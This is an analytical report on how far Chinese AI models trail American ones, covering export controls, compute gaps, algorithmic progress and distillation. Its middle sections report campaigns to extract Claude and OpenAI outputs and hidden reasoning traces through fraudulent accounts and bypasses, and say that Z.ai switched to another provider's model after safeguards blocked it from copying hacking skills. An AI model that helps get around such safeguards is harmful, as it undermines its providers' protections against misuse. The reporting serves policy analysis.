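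DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to JPMorganChase. Moonshot acknowledged that its K3 model trailed the best American models.

Chinese laboratories also have a commercial reason to release finished models quickly. Lambert thinks they originally released open models to attract users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Holding back a finished model would delay all three. The evidence is limited, but it fits a delay of weeks better than one of many months. Chinese companies have little reason to publish the dates that would show how long they wait.

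### China's draft export controls

Proposed Chinese rules could lengthen these delays. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on especially sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence and core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Models trained on less sensitive but still "important" data would need a licence, whatever their size.

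The draft also contains numerical thresholds. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, lists three of them:

- more than 10^26 operations of compute;
- more than 2 trillion parameters;
- ability among the top ten in the world.

If the first threshold refers to training, about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their FP16 speed would reach it in three months. K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen 3.8 both exceed the second. No Chinese model would meet the third based on the Artificial Analysis ranking of early December, in which American companies held all ten places.

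For comparing models, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The commerce ministry promised almost automatic licences for open-source releases and would exempt technology that is already public, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, but selling foreigners access through an app or a programming interface would not. The rules could therefore delay the publication of weights, but they would not block the access that testers need. They would affect comparisons of open-weight models much more than they would affect the public gap.

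Early signs suggest short delays. Companies already have to register before exporting a listed technology. According to the same CCTV-affiliated account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, six days after the announcement, and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment. MiniMax released its M4 model in early December.

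Beijing has considered stricter rules. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that the government is making clear that it can cut off foreign users, though it is not doing so now. If it did cut them off, foreign rankings would no longer include the best Chinese models. The gap between publicly ranked American and Chinese models would grow even if Chinese laboratories were catching up, and Americans could become too confident in their lead.

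### Theft and the spread of methods

Stealing a model could close much of the actual gap in a day. AI Frontiers gives two examples of weak security at American companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

Neither incident is evidence that China has obtained the weights of an American frontier model. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, and someone can have access to a model without having its weights. The incidents show that the US lead is at risk, but that lead does not shrink unless a model is stolen.

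The effect of a theft depends on what the thief can do with the model. Acharya and Delaney worry most about a model that can automate AI research, because they think China could use its energy supply to run it on a very large scale. But JPMorganChase finds that China is short of advanced AI servers, not buildings or power. A Chinese laboratory could therefore catch up with the American one by stealing its model, then fall behind again because it could run fewer copies and experiments. Protecting the lead could also slow American researchers down, because the strictest security may require networks cut off from the outside world.

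Methods spread much more routinely than weights do. Lambert traces one of K3's components, a more efficient way of handling long texts, to Gated Delta Networks, a technique researchers introduced in late 2024, building on an earlier design called Mamba. By mid-2026 Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia were all using related ideas. Moonshot says its changes to structure, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability.

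This shows how quickly open research reaches large models, but it is not evidence that American laboratories' secrets leak, because academics did much of the work and Moonshot published its own version. There is even less evidence that people carry secrets from one company to another. O'Brien mentions, for example, that Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh, but doctoral students mostly learn published science.

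Cloutier and colleagues claim more broadly that "nothing stays secret forever". They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each period, using benchmarks from that period.

| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time to match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
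| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

They conclude that the time halves with each period. Three periods are limited evidence for that, and the result for GPT-5.2 fits it less well. Llama is also American, so the first row doesn't measure a Chinese lag. Matching the first model of a period is easier than catching the leader, because the leading laboratories have usually released something better by then. The table does suggest that rivals now take about half a year to reproduce advances, down from more than a year.

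Knowing that a result is possible can save time. OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 showed competitors that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense. Major laboratories were already publishing research on this, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, by January 2025. Lambert argues that catching up costs less than inventing the next approach, because the follower can skip many of the failures.

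Followers learn less from a hidden model than from a released one, because they cannot test it and may not know it exists. If the developer announces a result, such as a new proof, followers learn that the goal is achievable but little about how to achieve it. Secrecy could therefore make a lead last longer, which weakens the argument that hidden leads disappear quickly.

### Whether an unused lead matters

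JPMorganChase argues that the competition depends less on who builds the best model than on who gets AI into wide use. It reasons that in many jobs, a model that is 90% as capable and much cheaper will beat one that few customers can afford. It cites estimates that worldwide downloads of Chinese and American models reached parity in 2025.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American start-ups and large firms were turning to Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). They considered this a security risk that would take years to undo. In July, O'Brien reported that software developers around the world were using GLM-5.2 and found it almost as good as the top American models, at a lower price.

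By August, Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. That was twice what OpenAI's programming interface had handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The two figures are months apart, and not all of Fireworks' traffic goes to Chinese models.

None of this shows that Chinese models are as capable as American ones. Airbnb can prefer a cheap model for answering customers' questions without believing it is the best. JPMorganChase does address ability, claiming that benchmarks overstate the real difference between the models, but SemiAnalysis's experience suggests the opposite. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's set of benchmarks, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

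Customers are also still paying for the best models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by more than $65 billion between May 2025 and August 2026. The price argument has also become less reliable, because the Chinese models' price advantage narrowed between July and December.

Adoption could still affect the actual gap indirectly. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees, because free competitors reduce the profits that American laboratories can spend on new models and make investors less willing to fund those laboratories. He expects this to slow progress somewhat, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies. JPMorganChase adds that each use of a model produces data and feedback for improving it. This holds when the developer runs the model itself, but a company that runs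 downloaded weights on its own servers need not send anything back.

Wide adoption matters much less for military and intelligence work. A single agency could do a lot of damage with a model that finds unknown software flaws, even if nobody else had access to it. Reuters' sources said Chinese officials feared that Washington might use Mythos in this way.

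## Whether Chinese progress depends on released American models

Delaying the release of American models may lengthen the US lead or only hide it, depending on how Chinese laboratories make progress. If they advance independently, they keep catching up during the delay. If they rely on distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, they can't learn from a new model until they can use it, so the delay slows them down.

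Suppose the actual gap is nine and a half months and the public gap is six, and American laboratories then start waiting three months longer before each release:

| Part of the extra delay that passes on to Chinese laboratories | Actual gap (months) | Public gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 3 |
| Half | 11 | 4.5 |
| All | 12.5 | 6 |

If withholding American models does not delay Chinese progress, it changes only the rankings. If it delays Chinese progress by the full three months, it adds that much to the American lead, and the public gap mainly reflects how long copying takes.

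### What distillation can and cannot transfer

In the original distillation technique, from 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, because companies sell access to its text, not its probabilities. Outsiders instead collect the text and train their own model to imitate it. The student can learn the teacher's answers and style. If the text includes the reasoning trace, the steps the teacher works through before answering, the student can also learn how to approach similar problems.

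Training on traces can improve a model far more than training on answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a small Llama model that solved under 1% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on questions and answers raised its score to 3%, while training on traces from American commercial models raised it to 52–55%. Part of that gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer, since even a small model should solve more than 1% of the problems. On harder competition problems, training on answers alone brought the score to 11%, and training on traces added only one to five points.

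American companies now hide their models' full reasoning traces or show customers only summaries. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found student models trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries.

A developer can also use a stronger model to clean training data or to grade the student model's outputs. But the developer still has to design the base model and train it on an enormous amount of text, because distillation does not supply one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that the student model's abilities depend partly on the compute available to train it.

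Skills that a model refuses to show are harder to copy, though perhaps not impossible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation can improve a student model's abilities in hacking and biology even when the copied text contains little about either. Models that the public can't use are better protected. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

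### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. In April, a White House memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3.

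Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. The last column below uses Nathan Lambert's assumption about the February figures, that each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 230–580 billion |
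| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | 120–300 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 34–85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | 4–10 billion |

These are large quantities. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an open American model whose developers used about 20 billion tokens of such data to teach it by example. But not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers.

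At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, which began in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. The Chinese companies have said little in public to help settle it. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in November either.

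The accusation about Fable and K3 is weaker than the general one. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot presented K3, and Fable was unavailable for part of that time. Anthropic's September report says that only one distillation case involved Fable, and this seems to be Z.ai's. According to the report, Moonshot mostly used the older Opus models. Moonshot could therefore have learned a good deal from Claude without Fable contributing much to K3.

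### Lambert's argument that distillation is not the main driver

Lambert accepts that Chinese laboratories distil American models and benefit from it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that distillation helps mostly at the start of post-training, the work that turns a base model into a useful one. Developers first show the model examples of good solutions, which a stronger model can supply cheaply. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model's successful attempts at problems.

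Reinforcement learning relies mainly on the student model's own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. Developers have greatly expanded this stage, so Lambert thinks distillation now contributes less to a model's final performance than it used to. The best model is not always the best teacher. Researchers building open models have had trouble replacing older teachers with stronger ones, and text from an unsuitable teacher can make a student worse.

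Beren (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other models. He notes that DeepSeek trained an early version of its R1 reasoning model from a base model using reinforcement learning alone. The method worked, although the training was less efficient and the resulting model less polished. Beren also argues that American laboratories pay human experts to write the solutions that Chinese laboratories take from American models. If Chinese laboratories lost access to those models, they could hire Chinese experts instead, although that would be slower and more expensive.

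The numbers of exchanges also give some support to Lambert's view. Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, and Z.ai had only a small fraction of Alibaba's number. Yet when Lambert ranked the world's AI companies by their best models in July, he put Moonshot third, Z.ai fifth and Alibaba eighth. If distillation were the main driver of progress, Alibaba should have ranked higher. The comparison is rough, because the companies used the data differently and some of it came too late to be used in the models Lambert ranked.

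CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the strongest case that Chinese progress does depend on released American models. It argues that well-funded companies in a very competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation unless it helped them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. CNAS also sees China's underdeveloped market for expert-written training data as a sign of dependence, though Beren expects that market could grow quickly if needed. Lambert has heard that a Chinese data industry is emerging, but with budgets far below Anthropic's.

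These positions are closer than they sound. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", and CNAS likewise says that it lets Chinese developers use fewer of their scarce chips. Distillation can save time without being the main reason a model is good. McGuire, who favours strict chip controls, also told CFR that it replaces only part of the training process. None of them estimates how many months it saves. According to CNAS, measuring that directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

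### Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude

When users ask K3 what it is, it often answers that it is Claude. Lambert thinks this comes from training on Claude's text, because a model that learns to predict text also learns the phrases that appear in it often. But a developer can also pick up some of Claude's text by accident, because it is all over the internet. Some of K3's answers could also have come from Claude itself, if Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges. Testers can rule that out by running the weights Moonshot has published.

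The resemblance extends beyond the name to the writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether leading models could tell which laboratory's model had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of most texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, but it attributed nearly all texts from K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Moonshot's training seems to have changed between K2.6 and K3, and the obvious explanation is greater use of Claude's outputs.

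Style is a poor measure of how much ability a model has copied, though. Fable 5.2 also recognised most texts from Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into all three, so even very heavy distillation may leave little trace in the style. The test also attributed most texts from the American model Grok 4.7 to OpenAI's GPT, so Chinese laboratories are not the only ones whose models resemble another company's. Grok 4.7 was not a leading model despite this resemblance.

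More technical tests cannot yet settle the matter either. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) looked for signs of distillation in several models, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's open-weight models. The paper describes those results as preliminary, partly because its method was validated on simple cases with a single teacher model.

### Kimi K3's weakness in hacking

K3 did much worse on the government's hacking tests than on general ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced hacking, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. The government testers had switched these safeguards off, which let them measure hacking skills in Claude that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

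This explanation is plausible, but several facts fit it badly:

- Chinese models were already weak at hacking before Anthropic strengthened its safeguards with Fable 5. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, was already far behind GPT-5 in November 2025.
- K3's early results on very hard mathematics problems also trailed those of much older American models, and American companies don't block mathematics.
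- If distillation improves hacking even when the copied text hardly mentions it, as Anthropic found, blocking those requests should leave a smaller hole.

Z.ai provides a more direct test. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to a leading model from another American company. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, though it still trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. Its lead over other open-weight models suggests the copying helped, but Z.ai may also have improved the model's hacking skills in other ways.

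### The delays of late 2026

If Chinese laboratories depend on the outputs of American models, their progress should slow when American companies make those outputs harder to get. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2026. Anthropic strengthened its detection of distillation when it launched Fable 5 in June and later added further protections for Claude's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes the company's defences. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

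Six days later, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind its plan to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the person said the new US rule on rented chips could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

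Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which extends an older 750-billion-parameter model. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

Safeguards have also slowed Moonshot's work, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If those models are nearly as useful as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the safeguards at those two companies will cause only a short delay. Similarly, withholding models would slow Chinese laboratories much less if some American companies kept releasing strong ones.

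Moonshot is more worried about chips. It rents compute abroad to train its models and usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas compute. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would come out in January 2027 at the usual pace, or in July 2027 or later without that compute. Moonshot has not lost all of it. The company is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

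The reports are the best evidence so far that safeguards against distillation slow Chinese laboratories down. They count against Beren's view that losing access would make little difference, but they are compatible with Lambert's. Losing a cheap source of data can delay a laboratory by weeks or months, even if it does most of the work itself. But the evidence comes from a few unnamed people, and the one who explained GLM-5.5's delay blamed safeguards only "partly".

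### Separating chips from distillation

The new chip rule probably didn't cause GLM-5.5 to miss its November date, because the rule came late in the month and doesn't affect existing rentals until February 17, 2027. But Z.ai could have been short of chips before the rule, and GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, which makes it harder to train regardless of the data Z.ai uses.

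The two causes will overlap even more from now on. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the US government and American laboratories as clamping down at the same time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, so Chinese companies have fewer new ones to copy.

The limits also make each other worse. A laboratory that can't distil has to spend more of its own compute on generating and checking data, and a laboratory that loses chips has more need of distillation. If both together delay a model by six months, there may be no correct way to divide the six months between them. Some later observations could still show which limit matters more:

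| Observation in 2027 | If chips matter more | If distillation matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Delays at Moonshot and Z.ai | Longer at Moonshot | Similar at both |
| When most delays begin | After February 17 | Before February 17 |
| Moonshot finds enough compute in Europe | K4 returns to schedule | K4 is still late |
| Weak points of the new models | Most subjects | Mainly subjects new to the laboratory |

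The comparison between Moonshot and Z.ai is useful because they depend on American chips to different degrees. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which uses Chinese chips, but Reuters' source expects the rule to delay Z.ai too.

The last row follows from Lambert's account of where distillation helps most. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. A frontier model's solutions to such problems could give a Chinese laboratory a starting point that would take longer to find through reinforcement learning alone. A chip shortage should weaken a model across more tasks, because it limits both the model's size and the length of its training.

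K4's writing style will also help show whether Moonshot still depends on American models. If K4 no longer reads like Claude but is still about as close to the American frontier as K3 was, Moonshot can do without Claude. If it reads like Google's Gemini instead, Moonshot has only switched to learning from a different American model.

The clearest evidence of independence would be a Chinese model that matched a skill no American company had released to the public. Mythos 5's hacking ability is the best current example, because Anthropic has published the model's scores but gives access only to vetted partners. A Chinese laboratory that reached the same scores would probably have done so mostly through its own work, unless somebody had stolen the model or copied it through a partner.

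## Why a 25-fold chip gap coincides with a model gap of months

At the growth rate McGuire gives for the largest training runs, Huawei's 25-fold deficit in compute is worth a little over two years, much more than the seven months by which Chinese models trail. World AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, which makes the same deficit worth:

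ln 25 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 2.7 years of growth

Seven months of the same growth is a factor of only:

3.3^(7/12) ≈ 2.0

If model quality depended only on compute, and Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, their models should be more than two and a half years behind American ones. A seven-month lag should require only a twofold difference in compute, which leaves a factor of about 12 to explain.

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind responded that export controls and the huge investment in data centers assume that computing power determines capability. Much of the factor of 12 has other causes, so it doesn't refute that assumption.

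### How rough the conversion is

The result depends on the growth rate used. The 3.3-fold rate is for all the chips in the world, but the 25-fold gap compares what two companies make in a year. The growth rate of new capacity may be a better match, and Epoch AI finds that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020.

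| Growth per year | What grows at this rate | A 25-fold gap in years | Seven months as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | New capacity | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 3.3-fold | Total capacity | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | Training compute of frontier models | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Each month of lag also covers more progress than it used to. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conversion leaves out improvements in algorithms, which matter more than the choice of growth rate.

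### From finished chips to finished models

A chip made in 2026 mostly contributes to models released in 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that one or two quarters pass between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data center. A training run then takes perhaps three months. The longest runs are getting longer, and Epoch AI expects them to approach nine months by around 2027, but thinks that going beyond that would not make economic sense. Developers also use most of a model's research compute some months before its release, and Epoch AI assumes a gap of one quarter. Together, these steps take nine to 18 months.

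This delay explains little of the mismatch, because it applies to both countries. It matters only insofar as the chip gap used to be smaller. Huawei made a little over 5% of Nvidia's compute in 2025, a 19-fold gap, which converts to about 2.5 years instead of 2.7. The delay accounts for about three months out of 32.

### Compute inside individual laboratories

National totals matter less than how much compute individual laboratories have. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs systems like those that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

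ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers can use 2.8 million H100e of compute, which is more than OpenAI's total. A single Chinese laboratory with all of it would have been the best equipped in the world, but Epoch AI described China's supply in 2025 as split among dozens of developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

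DeepSeek seems to be in a similar position. In a leaked talk to investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. That is about 10,000 H100e, or 0.6% of what OpenAI had. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, however.

Comparing laboratories instead of countries therefore reduces the gap from 25-fold to perhaps tenfold. The gap is probably larger for the smaller Chinese start-ups, which have much less compute than ByteDance and Alibaba but have made several of China's best models.

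### The final training run

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. Most of the rest goes to experiments.

They also estimate the size of Kimi K3's run. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so they borrow the figure of 35 trillion tokens from LongCat 2.0, a model by the Chinese delivery company Meituan:

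6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

Their own figure is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their FP16 speed could do that much computation in three months. This is 0.3% of the compute ChinaTalk estimates China can use, so a national shortage of chips does not prevent a training run of this size.

Huawei's chips could probably handle a training run the size of K3's too. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about seven weeks, compared with five days for the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, but that took less than half of K3's estimated compute, and LongCat is well below the frontier.

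The small size of the final run explains how a laboratory with little compute can train a large model, but it doesn't reduce the tenfold gap. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A follower gains an advantage only if it can skip experiments the leader had to do, and these two companies' spending suggests they can't skip most of them.

### Algorithmic progress and the follower's advantage

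A developer that arrives later needs less compute to reach the same level, because methods and data have improved in the meantime. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about a fifth as much compute to train as the original GPT-4 from March 2023. It scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

The speed of this progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold a year.

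*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, is at the other extreme. It tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute. That is close to what a follower needs to know, but the trend for each level is based on very few models. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average across levels, and the median is 16-fold.

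Evidence from Kimi K3 suggests a rate towards the lower end. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2, which took about a year. Comparing K3 with GPT-5 gives a similar rate of at least threefold a year, if both compute estimates are right. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, almost three times K3's, and K3 came out 11 months later with a higher score.

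The advantage is much smaller for a developer trying to take the lead. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released up to March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. But the compute that major developers needed to reach one fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or at least sixfold a year. The 80–90% figure depends heavily on GPT-4.5, which was very large and inefficient even by OpenAI's standards, so it may exaggerate the role of compute, but the difference between leading and following is still large.

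### Combining compute and algorithms

Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Suppose a follower has *R* times less compute than the leader but equally good algorithms. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year and efficiency by a factor *a*, the follower's models are as good as the leader's were *t* years ago, where:

t = ln R ÷ ln(g × a)

For a tenfold deficit, with *g* at 3.3 and *a* at 10:

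ln 10 ÷ ln 33 ≈ 0.66 years, or 8 months

The table gives the expected lag in months for three sizes of deficit. The 25-fold deficit is Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's, and the tenfold deficit is the rough gap between laboratories. The sevenfold deficit comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

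| Algorithmic progress per year | 25-fold deficit | 10-fold deficit | 7-fold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| 2-fold | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| 3-fold | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 50-fold | 8 | 5 | 5 |

At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress, a sevenfold or tenfold deficit implies a lag of seven or eight months, almost exactly what Epoch AI measures. The match is partly luck, because the plausible rates of progress give anything from five to 15 months. But it shows that a large chip gap can coexist with a small model gap.

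Assuming equal algorithms probably makes these estimated lags too short. Mertens and colleagues find that some developers consistently get more from their compute than others. Some algorithmic improvements also work better at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was six times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A laboratory with less compute would gain less from such an improvement, even if it knew how to copy it.

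### What is left for imports, distillation and unreleased models

Imports and older Nvidia chips explain a large part of the mismatch, because they are the main reason China's deficit in installed compute is about sevenfold instead of 25-fold. The smaller deficit shortens the expected lag from 11 months to seven if algorithmic progress is tenfold, and from 17 months to ten if it is threefold.

How much is left for distillation to explain depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times", but not completely. If it narrows the gap threefold, a tenfold gap has the effect of a 3.3-fold one. The expected lag is then about six months with threefold algorithmic progress, which is close to the measured lag. With tenfold progress, it is only four months, which is shorter than the measured lag.

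The second calculation probably counts distillation twice. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. A high estimate of algorithmic progress therefore already includes some distillation, so the two should not be added in full.

Unreleased American models could explain any remaining difference between the predicted lag and the public one. If algorithms improve threefold a year and distillation contributes little, a tenfold deficit predicts a lag of 12 months. That is five months more than the public lag, which a five-month hidden lead would explain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the difference is only about one month. The chip gap is therefore weak evidence for a large hidden lead, but it doesn't rule one out, because uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress alone changes the expected lag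 by more than the release delays documented so far.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

China's deficit in installed compute is likely to grow as its older Nvidia chips become a smaller part of the total. Chinese production, licensed imports and smuggling together come to about 5–8% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, so China is getting roughly 4% of the compute the world adds. The deficit will grow from sevenfold to about 15-fold by the end of 2027 if China keeps getting that share, the world's stock triples each year as it did in 2025, and the American share stays at 72%.

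The effect on models would be modest. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, each doubling of the deficit adds 2.4 months to the lag, and the expected lag would grow from seven months to nine. If they improve threefold, each doubling adds 3.6 months, and the expected lag would grow from ten months to 14. Most of the increase would appear in 2028 because of the delay between chips and models. In April, Epoch AI also thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years. It quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap may be widening.

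The gap between the largest data centers could widen faster. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, 7% as much as the largest American one, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028. The record computing capacity for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, Horinger will have less than 3% of the record capacity by early 2028. This would matter most if frontier training runs became far larger than K3's, which Horinger could complete in about two weeks on the assumptions that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham use.

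The explanations lead to different forecasts:

| Main reason the model gap is small | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips take about a year to reach models | The gap starts to widen | It widens further as the chips of 2027 come into use |
| Imported and rented chips make up for Huawei's low output | The gap widens after the US rental rule takes full effect in February | It stays wide unless licences, smuggling or Chinese chips replace the lost compute |
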